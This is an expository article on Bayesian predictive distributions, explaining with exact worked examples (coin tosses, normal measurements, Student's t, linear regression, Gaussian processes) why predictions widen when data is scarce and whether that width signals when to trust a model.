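# Why Bayesian predictions are wider when data is scarce, and whether their width shows when to trust a model

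## What a predictive distribution is and where its width comes from

In Bayesian statistics, a predictive distribution is the probability distribution of a new observation, given the observations so far. It might give the chance that a patient relapses within a year, or a range of masses for a black hole. Its width is how widely it spreads probability over different outcomes. A prediction can be wide because the outcome depends partly on chance, and because the data leave it uncertain how the process behind the outcome works. This second uncertainty is greater when data is scarce, so Bayesian predictions tend to start wide and narrow as observations come in. Much of the interest in this effect comes from the hope that the width can show when a particular prediction deserves little trust.

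### Parameters, priors and posteriors

A statistical model is a family of candidate descriptions of a process. Its parameter, written $\theta$, is the number or list of numbers that picks out one of them. For example, $\theta$ could be the probability of heads for a coin that may be bent, or the full list of weights in a neural network, which can contain billions of numbers.

Fix the parameter, and the model gives a probability for any dataset $D$. Hold the dataset fixed instead and let the parameter vary, and the same expression, $p(D\mid\theta)$, becomes the likelihood: a score for how well each parameter value accounts for what happened. The prior, $p(\theta)$, is a probability distribution over parameter values that the modeller sets down before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over parameter values after the data has come in:

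$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It is the same for every $\theta$ and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

A small dataset leaves the posterior wide because a few observations barely distinguish between similar parameter values. If the observations are independent once the parameter is fixed, the likelihood is a product with one factor per observation. When one parameter value fits slightly worse than its neighbour, each observation lowers its relative likelihood by a small factor. The combined effect hardly matters after five observations and is usually decisive after five thousand. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, plot this for a coin-like process: after one observation the posterior still looks much like the prior, and after 10,000 it is concentrated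 near the true probability. They also point out that the posterior is sensitive to the choice of prior in small samples. The choice of prior therefore determines a good part of the width of the early predictions.

### Averaging over the posterior, or plugging in one estimate

The posterior concerns parameters, which nobody observes. To get a prediction for an outcome $y_*$ at an input $x_*$ (say, a patient's age and test results), take the forecast under each parameter value, weight it by that value's posterior probability, and add up:

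$$p(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\int p(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

This is the predictive distribution. The formula assumes that once the parameter is known, the old data gives no further information about the new outcome. A computer can approximate the integral by repeatedly drawing a parameter value from the posterior and then drawing an outcome from the model with that value. The histogram of these outcomes approximates the predictive distribution. For large models, drawing from the posterior is the hard part. Predictions have a practical advantage over statements about parameters because anyone can wait for the outcome and check whether it fell inside the stated range. Haußmann and colleagues give this as their reason for concentrating on predictions.

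The common shortcut is the plug-in prediction, $p(y_*\mid x_*,\hat\theta)$, which treats a single best estimate $\hat\theta$ as if it were certain. This estimate is usually the value with the highest likelihood or posterior probability. Ordinary neural networks make plug-in predictions. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes standard training as essentially maximum likelihood, so the trained network outputs probabilities but "no information about the confidence in these probabilities".

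For normally distributed measurements with a known variance of 1, *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) compares the plug-in and Bayesian predictions. They have the same centre, but the Bayesian one has extra variance equal to one over the number of past measurements. This difference is small when there is plenty of data, but with little data the plug-in prediction can fail badly. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) gives the example of a trial that succeeds with probability $\theta^*$ but fails $n$ times in a row, which happens with probability $(1-\theta^*)^n$. The highest-likelihood estimate of the success rate is then zero, so the plug-in prediction is that every future trial will fail. The Bayesian prediction avoids this if the posterior keeps any weight on other success rates.

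When the outcome is a yes or a no, the prediction is a single probability, and a "wider" prediction is one closer to one half. *Progression to the mean* (2026) compares plug-in and Bayesian predictions for clinical risk models, where an S-shaped logistic curve turns a patient's score into a probability. The plug-in risk is the median of the posterior distribution of that patient's risk, and the Bayesian prediction is its mean. If the posterior for the score is symmetric, the shape of the curve puts the mean closer to one half than the median is. Under standard conditions, the gap between the two predictions closes as data accumulates.

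### Splitting the variance

For numerical outcomes, a short derivation shows exactly where the extra width comes from. Write $m(\theta)$ for the mean of $y_*$ under parameter $\theta$, $v(\theta)$ for its variance under that parameter, and $\bar m$ for the average of $m(\theta)$ over the posterior, which is also the mean of the predictive distribution. Then

$$y_*-\bar m=\bigl(y_*-m(\theta)\bigr)+\bigl(m(\theta)-\bar m\bigr).$$

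Square both sides and average, first over outcomes with $\theta$ fixed, then over the posterior. The cross term drops out, because for any fixed $\theta$ the first bracket averages to zero and the second is a constant. What remains is the law of total variance for a future observation:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\bigl[v(\theta)\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}_{\theta\mid D}\bigl[m(\theta)\bigr]$$

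The first term is the average noise variance. The second is the variance of the predicted mean as the parameter ranges over the posterior. For a normal model, *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance* (Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke, 2026) interprets the first term as the intrinsic variance of the next observation and the second as the extra variability from not knowing the parameter. A plug-in prediction keeps an estimate of the first term and drops the second.

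The second term grows when data is scarce. With more data, the first term settles at the real noise level, while the second can go to zero. Applying the same law to $m(\theta)$ shows that the expected value of the second term after one more observation equals its present value minus the variance of the revised mean. On average, another observation therefore lowers the second term or leaves it unchanged. But this average is over the observations that the model predicts, and a single surprising one can increase the term.

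The second term also depends on the input for which the prediction is made. In the linear models of *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), the predictive variance is $\sigma^2+\phi(x_*)^{\top}S_N\,\phi(x_*)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the measurement noise, $S_N$ describes the spread of the posterior after $N$ observations and $\phi(x_*)$ holds the features of the new input. The textbook's example is predicting the mass of a galaxy's central black hole from how widely the speeds of the galaxy's stars vary. The posterior is the same for every galaxy, but the second term differs between galaxies. For a straight-line fit, it is smallest in the middle of the data and grows towards the edges and beyond.

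Chaudhuri and colleagues note that the second term shrinks whenever the predicted means vary little across parameter values, and that a modeller can cause this, even inadvertently, by choosing a family whose members all resemble one another. A narrow prediction can therefore come from having a lot of data or from choosing such a family, and we can't tell which from the variance alone.

### The same split for class labels

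Labels such as "cat" and "dog" have no natural variance, so researchers use entropy, $H[p]=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$. It is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when every label is equally likely. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out the variance split above together with its entropy counterpart:

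$$H\bigl[p(y_*\mid x_*,D)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\,H\bigl[p(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\bigr]+I(y_*;\theta\mid x_*,D)$$

Total entropy equals the average entropy that would remain if the parameters were known, plus the mutual information between the label and the parameters. Mutual information is how much learning one quantity is expected to reduce uncertainty about the other, and it is the same whichever one is learned.

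Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) had earlier used that symmetry in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. To choose which example to label next, they needed the expected drop in uncertainty about the parameters. Computing this directly requires the entropy of a distribution over a huge parameter space and a new posterior for every possible label of every candidate example. The symmetry let them compute the same quantity using only the entropies of labels and the current posterior. They interpreted it as a measure of disagreement between parameter values, because it is high when the averaged prediction is uncertain but individual parameter values each give a confident answer.

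Suppose the averaged prediction for a photograph is half cat, half dog. The picture may be blurred, so that every plausible parameter value gives even odds, or half the posterior weight may be on values that give "cat" with certainty and the other half on values that give "dog" with certainty. Total entropy is one bit in both cases, but it is all average conditional entropy in the first and all mutual information in the second. Telling the cases apart requires the individual predictions, because their average is the same. In practice, people draw a set of parameter values or train several networks, then estimate the mutual information by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction. Researchers disagree about how well this difference isolates ignorance.

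### Ignorance and chance

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of predictive uncertainty that comes from not knowing the parameters, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, usually called noise, is the part that would remain if the parameters were known. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may give even odds on both, but looking in a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

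Where the line falls depends on the model. A die roll is random in a model that ignores how the die left the hand and predictable, in principle, in one that tracks it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly call the split a modelling convention. (Haußmann and colleagues make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, where standard theory leaves nothing further to track.)

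More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if the data bears on the prediction being made. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a process in which a hidden bit fixes the label at one input but has no influence at another, where labels are fair coin flips. If all the training data comes from the second input, the mutual information between the hidden bit and the label at the first input stays at one bit however large the dataset grows. A single label from the first input reduces it to zero.

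### Checking a stated width against outcomes

Coverage is how often, over repeated datasets, a stated interval contains the outcome. A method that issues 95% intervals has correct coverage if about 95% of outcomes fall inside them; a lower figure means the intervals are overconfident. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a probability of 0.7 should happen. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting predictions into bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Because coverage is measured at one chosen level while calibration concerns probabilities at every level, a model can have correct coverage at 95% and still be badly off at other levels.

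If the true parameter is drawn from the prior and the data follow the likelihood, a 95% Bayesian predictive interval contains the outcome with probability exactly 0.95 given any dataset, and therefore also on average over datasets. This guarantee does not hold for a single fixed true parameter, although in well-behaved models the coverage approaches 95% as the amount of data grows.

A model can have either property and still be wrong. Haußmann and colleagues observe that a method can have correct coverage even when no member of its family matches the true process. Both properties are also averages, so intervals that are too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones can still contain the true value 95% of the time overall. Statisticians call this average marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is a much stronger requirement, that the 95% hold at each input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman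 give the example of a patient, who wants to know how reliable the test result is in her own case and has little use for its average reliability.

### Two claims about the width

One claim is that the epistemic part of the width is large where observations are few and shrinks as they accumulate. Some researchers require any measure of epistemic uncertainty to behave this way. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) tests this by training a classifier on growing subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, and finds that the uncertainty on a fixed test set falls as the subsets grow. This confirms the direction of the change but does not show whether the amount of uncertainty was right at any subset size.

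Whether data is scarce also depends on how much there is to learn. Depeweg and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to 7,500 random moves in a small simulated world and found that epistemic uncertainty was highest in one corner, although data was scarcest in another. In the first corner, the simulation returns the agent to the start when it crosses the boundary, which makes the dynamics there harder to learn.

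The other claim is that the width tells a user when to trust the model. Gillis and Trappenberg argue that people may not question a model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer, whereas high reported uncertainty lets a person step in before anyone acts on the answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses similar reasoning to propose a safer "Scientist AI". This system would keep a Bayesian posterior over competing theories, on the grounds that ignoring plausible alternatives produces wrong and overconfident predictions, which raise the risk of harm.

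This is a much stronger claim than the first. Every term in the decompositions above comes from the model's own prior and likelihood, and none accounts for the possibility that the whole model family is wrong or that conditions have changed since training. The width could track the amount of data perfectly and still be small when the prediction is badly wrong.

Evidence on whether Bayesian predictions are wider when data is scarce comes from exact calculations, theorems, simulations with a known answer, and measurements on networks trained with increasing amounts of data. Evidence on whether that width shows when to trust a model comes from the theory of what happens when none of the candidate models is true, tests on inputs unlike the training data, and systems that act on their own uncertainty.

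## Worked calculations in models that can be solved exactly

For a neural network, a computer has to approximate the average over the posterior, and errors in the approximation can change the width of the prediction. In a few simpler models, the whole calculation can be done exactly on paper. This gives a formula for the width that includes the number of observations, so we can work out from it whether predictions are wider when data is scarce, and what else the width depends on, without running an experiment.

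### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability $\theta$, and take a uniform prior, which gives every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 the same density. If $n$ tosses produce $r$ heads, the likelihood is $\theta^r(1-\theta)^{n-r}$, with one factor of $\theta$ for each head and one factor of $1-\theta$ for each tail. The prior density is 1 everywhere, so the posterior is proportional to the likelihood. A standard integral supplies the constant that makes it add up to one:

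$$\int_0^1\theta^{a}(1-\theta)^{b}\,d\theta=\frac{a!\,b!}{(a+b+1)!}$$

Statisticians call this posterior a Beta distribution, with parameters $r+1$ and $n-r+1$. Given $\theta$, the next toss lands heads with probability $\theta$, so the predictive probability of heads is the posterior mean of $\theta$:

$$p(\text{heads}\mid D)=\frac{\int_0^1\theta^{r+1}(1-\theta)^{n-r}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{r}(1-\theta)^{n-r}\,d\theta}=\frac{(r+1)!\,(n-r)!\,/\,(n+2)!}{r!\,(n-r)!\,/\,(n+1)!}=\frac{r+1}{n+2}$$

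After three heads in three tosses, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 4/5 that the next toss will land heads, whereas the plug-in prediction is that every future toss will land heads. Laplace's probability rises to 11/12 after ten heads in a row and to 101/102 after a hundred.

The added 1 and 2 come from counting gaps on a line. Suppose $\theta$ is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, and each toss is another random point that counts as heads if it lands to the left of $\theta$. After $n$ tosses, the $n+1$ points divide the line into $n+2$ gaps. The next point is equally likely to land in any gap, averaged over all the places where the existing points might be. If $r$ tosses were heads, $r+1$ of the gaps are to the left of $\theta$, so the chance of heads on the next toss is $(r+1)/(n+2)$.

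Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces the rule to Thomas Bayes, whose essay Richard Price published in 1764, and to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who apparently arrived at the method independently a decade later. In a notorious example, Laplace took recorded history to be 1,826,213 days long, with a sunrise every day, and put the odds of another sunrise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. The arithmetic is right for the model, but the model makes two assumptions that don't naturally describe the solar system: the trials are independent with one unknown probability, and every value of that probability is equally plausible beforehand. Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt state both assumptions before their proof in *Laplace's Rule of Succession*.

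The rule also holds when the unobservable probability $\theta$ is replaced by a fraction that anybody could in principle find by counting. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad considered an urn that holds a finite but unknown number of balls, each black or white, with every fraction of black balls equally likely beforehand. Someone draws $m$ balls without replacement, and all of them are black. As Zabell recounts, the probability that the next ball is black is again $(m+1)/(m+2)$, however many balls the urn held. Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier had already found this in 1799.

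The variance split is simple for the coin. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and $m$ is the predictive probability of heads, then the total variance of the next toss is $m(1-m)$. The variance of the Beta posterior is $m(1-m)/(n+3)$, so the epistemic share is $1/(n+3)$. This share is one third before the first toss, one thirteenth after ten tosses and about 0.1% after a thousand.

This share falls with every toss, whatever the result, but the epistemic variance itself can rise. It is 0.027 after three heads in a row, and a tail on the fourth toss raises it to 0.032 because moderate values of $\theta$ have become more plausible again. If exactly half the tosses land heads, the prediction for the next toss is one half after ten tosses and after a thousand, so only a joint forecast of several tosses could show how much data there was.

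Other priors give different early predictions. *Week 3*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, starts from a Beta prior with parameters $p$ and $q$, which are added to the counts as if the modeller had already seen $p$ heads and $q$ tails. The uniform prior is the case $p=q=1$. Someone who is nearly sure that the coin is fair might choose $p=q=50$, and after three heads in three tosses would predict heads with probability 53/103, or 0.51, instead of the 0.80 given by the uniform prior. This prediction is better if the coin is close to fair, but can be worse if the coin is biased towards heads.

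### Measurements with known noise

Now suppose that each of $n$ measurements $y_1,\dots,y_n$ equals an unknown quantity $\mu$ plus normally distributed noise with known variance $\sigma^2$. Take a flat prior, which gives all values of $\mu$ equal weight. The posterior is then proportional to the likelihood, $\exp\bigl(-\sum_i(y_i-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2\bigr)$. Writing $\bar y$ for the average measurement, the sum separates into two parts:

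$$\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\mu)^2=\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\bar y)^2+n(\mu-\bar y)^2$$

The first part does not contain $\mu$, so it affects only the constant in front. The second part is the exponent of a normal distribution with mean $\bar y$ and variance $\sigma^2/n$, which is the posterior for $\mu$.

A new measurement is $\mu$ plus fresh noise. The noise is independent of everything that determined the posterior, so the variances add:

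$$\mathrm{Var}(y_*\mid D)=\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}=\sigma^2\Bigl(1+\frac1n\Bigr)$$

After one measurement, the predictive variance is twice the noise variance $\sigma^2$, and a 95% interval is 41% wider than it would be if $\mu$ were known. The interval is 10% wider after five measurements, 5% after ten and 0.5% after a hundred. The noise variance remains in the predictive variance however large the sample is.

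A flat prior over all real numbers is not a probability distribution, because it cannot add up to one. The notes from Lancaster University obtain it as the limit of a normal prior whose variance $\sigma_0^2$ grows without bound. For finite $\sigma_0^2$, the predictive variance is $\sigma^2\bigl(1+1/(n+\kappa)\bigr)$, where $\kappa=\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2$, so the prior reduces the variance as much as $\kappa$ extra measurements would. With no data, the variance is $\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2$, so the initial width comes entirely from the modeller's assumptions.

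The factor $1+1/n$ found for the normal distribution also appears for Poisson counts, such as the number of calls arriving in an hour. When the rate is known, the variance of a Poisson count equals the rate. With a conjugate prior (one whose posterior belongs to the same family) made as weak as possible, the posterior for the rate has mean $\bar y$ and variance $\bar y/n$. The predictive variance is then $\bar y(1+1/n)$.

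### Measurements with unknown noise

In practice the noise level is usually unknown too, and with very few measurements this matters far more than not knowing $\mu$. The standard reference prior is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, which amounts to a flat prior on $\mu$ and on the logarithm of $\sigma$. Let $s^2=\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2/(n-1)$ be the sample variance. With the same separation of the sum as before, Vehtari's slides *BDA lecture 3* derive the joint posterior:

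$$p(\mu,\sigma^2\mid D)\propto\sigma^{-n-2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(n-1)s^2+n(\bar y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

To get the posterior for $\sigma^2$ alone, integrate over $\mu$. The integral of the part containing $\mu$ is proportional to $\sigma$, which leaves

$$p(\sigma^2\mid D)\propto\sigma^{-n-1}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(n-1)s^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

For any given $\sigma^2$, the previous calculation applies, and the new measurement is normal with mean $\bar y$ and variance $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$. Multiply this normal density by the posterior for $\sigma^2$ and integrate over $\sigma^2$. The integral has the form $\int_0^\infty v^{-k-1}e^{-a/v}\,dv=\Gamma(k)/a^k$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Here $k=n/2$ and $2a=(n-1)s^2+(y_*-\bar y)^2/(1+1/n)$, so

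$$p(y_*\mid D)\propto\left(1+\frac{t^2}{n-1}\right)^{-n/2},\qquad t=\frac{y_*-\bar y}{s\sqrt{1+1/n}}.$$

This is Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal. Its 95% interval extends a certain number of sample standard deviations on each side of $\bar y$:

| Measurements $n$ | Factor for the unknown mean, $\sqrt{1+1/n}$ | Multiplier from the t distribution | 95% half-width, in units of $s$ |
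|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.225 | 12.71 | 15.56 |
| 3 | 1.155 | 4.30 | 4.97 |
| 5 | 1.095 | 2.78 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 1.049 | 2.26 | 2.37 |
| 20 | 1.025 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 1.98 | 1.99 |
| Limit | 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

A plug-in prediction that treated $\bar y$ and $s$ as the true mean and standard deviation would use 1.96 in every row. For normal data, intervals with the half-widths in the last column also have 95% coverage at every sample size.

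The values in the second column come from not knowing the mean. The average of a few measurements differs from $\mu$, and this error adds to the noise in the new measurement. Even with two measurements, it widens the interval by only 22%.

The multiplier exceeds 1.96 because $s$ may be a poor estimate of $\sigma$. Two measurements can happen to fall close together even if the noise is large. The posterior probability that $\sigma$ is more than twice $s$ is 38% after two measurements and about 1% after ten. Averaging over $\sigma$ mixes narrow normal curves with very broad ones, which produce the heavy tails. At $n=2$, the resulting interval is more than six times as wide as it would be if $\sigma$ were known to equal $s$.

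Most of this widening is in the tails. With two measurements, the interval containing the middle half of the predictive probability extends $1.22s$ on each side, compared with $0.67s$ for the plug-in prediction. It is less than twice as wide as the plug-in interval, whereas the 95% interval is eight times as wide. With two or three measurements, extreme outcomes keep so much probability that the predictive variance is infinite, so an interval describes the width better than the variance does in very small samples.

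The variance split also treats the two causes differently. With five measurements the predictive variance is $2.4s^2$, of which $0.4s^2$ comes from the unknown mean and $2s^2$ is the posterior average of the noise variance. That average is above $s^2$ because the posterior for $\sigma^2$ has a long upper tail. The split therefore counts the effect of not knowing $\sigma$ as noise, even though it comes from having little data. Mutual information between the outcome and the parameters does include this effect, since a new measurement is informative about $\sigma$ as well as $\mu$.

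The first rows of the table depend heavily on the prior. Minka (1998), in *Inferring a Gaussian distribution*, starts from a different prior that is also meant to be uninformative, in which the spread of plausible means depends on $\sigma$. The prediction is again a t distribution, but with $n$ degrees of freedom and a slightly smaller scale. Its 95% half-width is $3.73s$ instead of $15.56s$ for two measurements, $2.52s$ instead of $3.04s$ for five, and $1.98s$ instead of $1.99s$ for a hundred. Both calculations are exact, and both give wider predictions when data is scarce. With two measurements, though, the choice between two supposedly uninformative priors changes the width by a factor of about four, so the exact figure of $15.56s$ is not very meaningful.

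### Fitting a straight line

The models so far make the same prediction for every new case. In regression the prediction depends on an input $x$, and so does its width. Let $\phi(x)$ be a list of features computed from the input, and suppose that

$$y=\phi(x)^{\top}w+\varepsilon,$$

where $w$ is a list of unknown coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with known variance $\sigma^2$. For a straight line, $\phi(x)=(1,x)$, and $w$ contains the intercept and the slope. Give $w$ a normal prior with mean zero and covariance matrix $S_0$. The logarithm of the posterior is then, up to a constant,

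$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(y_i-\phi(x_i)^{\top}w\bigr)^2-\frac12\,w^{\top}S_0^{-1}w.$$

Multiply out the square and collect the terms that are quadratic in $w$. They come to $-\tfrac12 w^{\top}S^{-1}w$, where

$$S^{-1}=S_0^{-1}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top}.$$

An expression that is quadratic in $w$ is the logarithm of a normal density, so the posterior is normal with covariance $S$. The outcomes $y_i$ appear only in the linear terms, which shift the centre of the posterior and leave its spread alone. For a new input $x_*$, the quantity $\phi(x_*)^{\top}w$ is a weighted sum of the coefficients, and its posterior variance is $\phi(x_*)^{\top}S\,\phi(x_*)$. Adding independent noise gives the predictive variance:

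$$\mathrm{Var}(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\sigma^2+\phi(x_*)^{\top}S\,\phi(x_*)$$

Recent machine-learning work, such as *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), still uses this formula as a reference case.

To see how it behaves, take a line with noise variance 1, a flat prior on both coefficients, and one observation at each of $x=-1$, $0$ and $1$. The features are $(1,-1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so

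$$S^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}1/3&0\\0&1/2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(y_*\mid x_*,D)=1+\frac13+\frac{x_*^2}{2}.$$

The $1/3$ comes from uncertainty about the line's height and is the $1/n$ term from the earlier examples, with $n=3$. The last term comes from uncertainty about the slope. The line pivots at $x=0$, so an error in the slope has no effect there. The error's effect is five times as large at $x=5$ as at $x=1$, so its contribution to the variance is 25 times as large. The total variance is therefore 1.33 at $x=0$, in the middle of the data, and 13.83 at $x=5$.

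Different sets of observations give very different results at the two inputs:

| Observations | Predictive variance at $x=0$ | Predictive variance at $x=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| One at each of −1, 0 and 1 | 1.33 | 13.83 |
| Ten at each of −1, 0 and 1 | 1.03 | 2.28 |
| One at each of −1, 0, 1 and 5 | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| Three at 0 | 1.33 | Infinite |

With ten observations at each place, $S$ falls to a tenth of its earlier value, and so does the epistemic variance at every $x$. The total predictive variance changes little at $x=0$, because most of it was already noise. At $x=5$ it falls by five sixths, but even with thirty observations in total it is still more than double the noise variance.

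One extra observation at $x=5$ reduces the epistemic variance there more than 27 extra observations near the centre do. An observation at an input with epistemic variance $v$ reduces that variance to $\sigma^2v/(\sigma^2+v)$, here from 12.83 to 0.93. The result is always less than the noise variance $\sigma^2$, however large $v$ was. This is why it is efficient to collect data where the model is most uncertain, at least if predictions there are worth having.

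The last row has as many observations as the first, and the same variance at $x=0$. Repeated measurements at one input give no information about the slope, and a flat prior doesn't limit it, so the variance at $x=5$ is infinite. A proper prior would make that variance finite, but the part due to the slope would come from the prior, and more observations at 0 would not reduce it.

With fixed noise, an additional observation never makes this model's predictions wider. Each one adds $\phi\phi^{\top}/\sigma^2$ to $S^{-1}$, so the posterior variance of any weighted sum of coefficients falls or stays the same. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) gives this result and adds that the predictive variance tends to $\sigma^2$ as the number of observations grows. That limit holds only if the inputs vary enough to determine every coefficient that affects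 the prediction. The inputs in the last row of the table do not.

### A Gaussian process

A straight-line model becomes very uncertain far from the data because of its features, but Bayesian regression with other features may not. Suppose the features are a few bumps, each centred on some input and close to zero elsewhere. Far from all the bumps, $\phi(x_*)$ is almost zero, so the epistemic variance $\phi(x_*)^{\top}S\,\phi(x_*)$ is too, even if there is no data nearby. This happens because every function that is plausible under the prior is nearly zero there.

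A Gaussian process with a suitable kernel avoids this problem. It is a prior over functions under which any finite set of function values is jointly normal. The kernel, $k(x,x')$, gives the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2}\right)$$

Every function value has prior variance 1. Values are almost perfectly correlated at nearby inputs and almost independent at distant ones, so functions from this prior are smooth. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression*, show that a linear model with a normal prior is itself a Gaussian process, with kernel $\phi(x)^{\top}S_0\,\phi(x')$. Conversely, the squared-exponential kernel corresponds to a linear model with infinitely many bump-shaped features, so every region has bumps.

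The variance formula needs only one fact about jointly normal quantities, that they are independent if they are uncorrelated. Suppose the function has prior mean zero and there is a single noisy observation $y_1=f(x_1)+\varepsilon$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. To predict the value $f_*$ at a new input $x_*$, write

$$f_*=c\,y_1+R,$$

and choose the number $c$ so that the remainder $R$ is uncorrelated with $y_1$. The covariance of $f_*$ with $y_1$ is $k(x_*,x_1)$ and the variance of $y_1$ is $k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2$, so $c$ has to be the first divided by the second. The remainder is then independent of $y_1$. Once $y_1$ is known, $c\,y_1$ is a constant, and all the remaining uncertainty is in $R$:

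$$\mathrm{Var}(f_*\mid y_1)=k(x_*,x_*)-\frac{k(x_*,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the observation. The same argument with $n$ observations gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(f_*\mid D)=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_*,$$

where $k_*$ lists the covariances between $f_*$ and the function values at the observed inputs, $K$ holds the covariances among those values, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse prevents double counting when observations overlap in what they contribute. To predict a new measurement instead of the function value, add $\sigma^2$.

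For one observation at $x_1=0$ with noise variance 0.1, the formula reduces to $1-e^{-d^2}/1.1$, where $d$ is the distance from the observation:

| Distance $d$ | Variance of the function value | Variance of a new measurement | 95% half-width for the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.191 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.292 | 0.392 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.666 | 0.766 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.983 | 1.083 | 2.04 |
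| 3 | 0.9999 | 1.0999 | 2.06 |

At distance 3 the observation has almost no effect, and the prediction is practically the same as the prior's. Unlimited observations at $x=0$ would reduce the variance of the function value there to zero, but they would lower it only from 0.666 to 0.632 at distance 1, and from 0.983 to 0.982 at distance 2.

Garnett's chapter *Gaussian Processes* shows that, after one observation, the posterior standard deviation of a function value is its prior standard deviation multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the observation and that value. Under the squared-exponential kernel, $\rho$ falls to zero with distance, so the width returns to its prior value and stops growing. The width for a straight line, by contrast, keeps growing. Observations in the middle remain informative at any distance because the line's height and slope affect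 it everywhere, but the line's prior variance grows with the square of the distance, and the variance that remains after the observations grows with it. Far from the data, both widths follow from what the modeller assumed about the function there.

The assumed rate at which correlations fade matters just as much. With the same single observation, increasing the kernel's length-scale from 1 to 3, so that correlations reach three times as far, reduces the variance of the function value at distance 2 from 0.983 to 0.417.

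### Locations matter, observed values may not

Neither the regression formula nor the Gaussian process formula contains the observed outcomes, so with the kernel and the noise variance fixed, the width depends only on where the observations were made. Rasmussen and Williams describe this as a property of the normal distribution. It follows from the derivation above, where the remainder $R$ has the same variance whatever value $y_1$ takes. An experimenter can therefore calculate how narrow the predictions will be before taking any measurements, and can compare different places to take them.

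The width therefore also does not change when the data contradicts the model. In the earlier straight-line example with noise variance 1, if the observations at −1, 0 and 1 are 10, −20 and 10, the best-fitting line is flat at zero and misses the points by 10, 20 and 10 noise standard deviations. Such data is practically impossible under the model, but the predictive variance at $x=0$ is still 1.33, the same as if all three points lay on the line.

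In the coin model and the normal model with unknown noise, the width also depends on the observed values. A mixed record of heads and tails leaves more variance than an unbroken run of heads of the same length. The t interval is proportional to $s$, so scattered measurements widen it. Treating the noise variance in the line example as unknown would also make the prediction very wide, because the misses imply a noise standard deviation of about 24 instead of 1. However, the model would still treat as noise what might really be a curve.

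Users of Gaussian processes seldom know the right kernel and noise level in advance, so they usually choose the settings that make the observed data most probable. The observed values then affect the width indirectly, through these settings. Rasmussen and Williams show how large the effect can be. They generated data from a Gaussian process with length-scale 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the length-scale at a wrong value and refitted the other settings. With a length-scale of 0.3, the fitted noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, and the error bars grew rapidly away from each point. With a length-scale of 3, it rose to 0.89, about 80 times the true noise in terms of variance, and the fit to the same data was a slowly varying function with heavy noise.

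In this example the probability of the data clearly favoured the correct settings. With fewer observations, several length-scales can fit about equally well. If a Bayesian prediction plugs in only the best of them, its width includes the uncertainty about the function but leaves out the uncertainty about the length-scale.

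## Theorems on how fast predictions narrow and what the extra width gains

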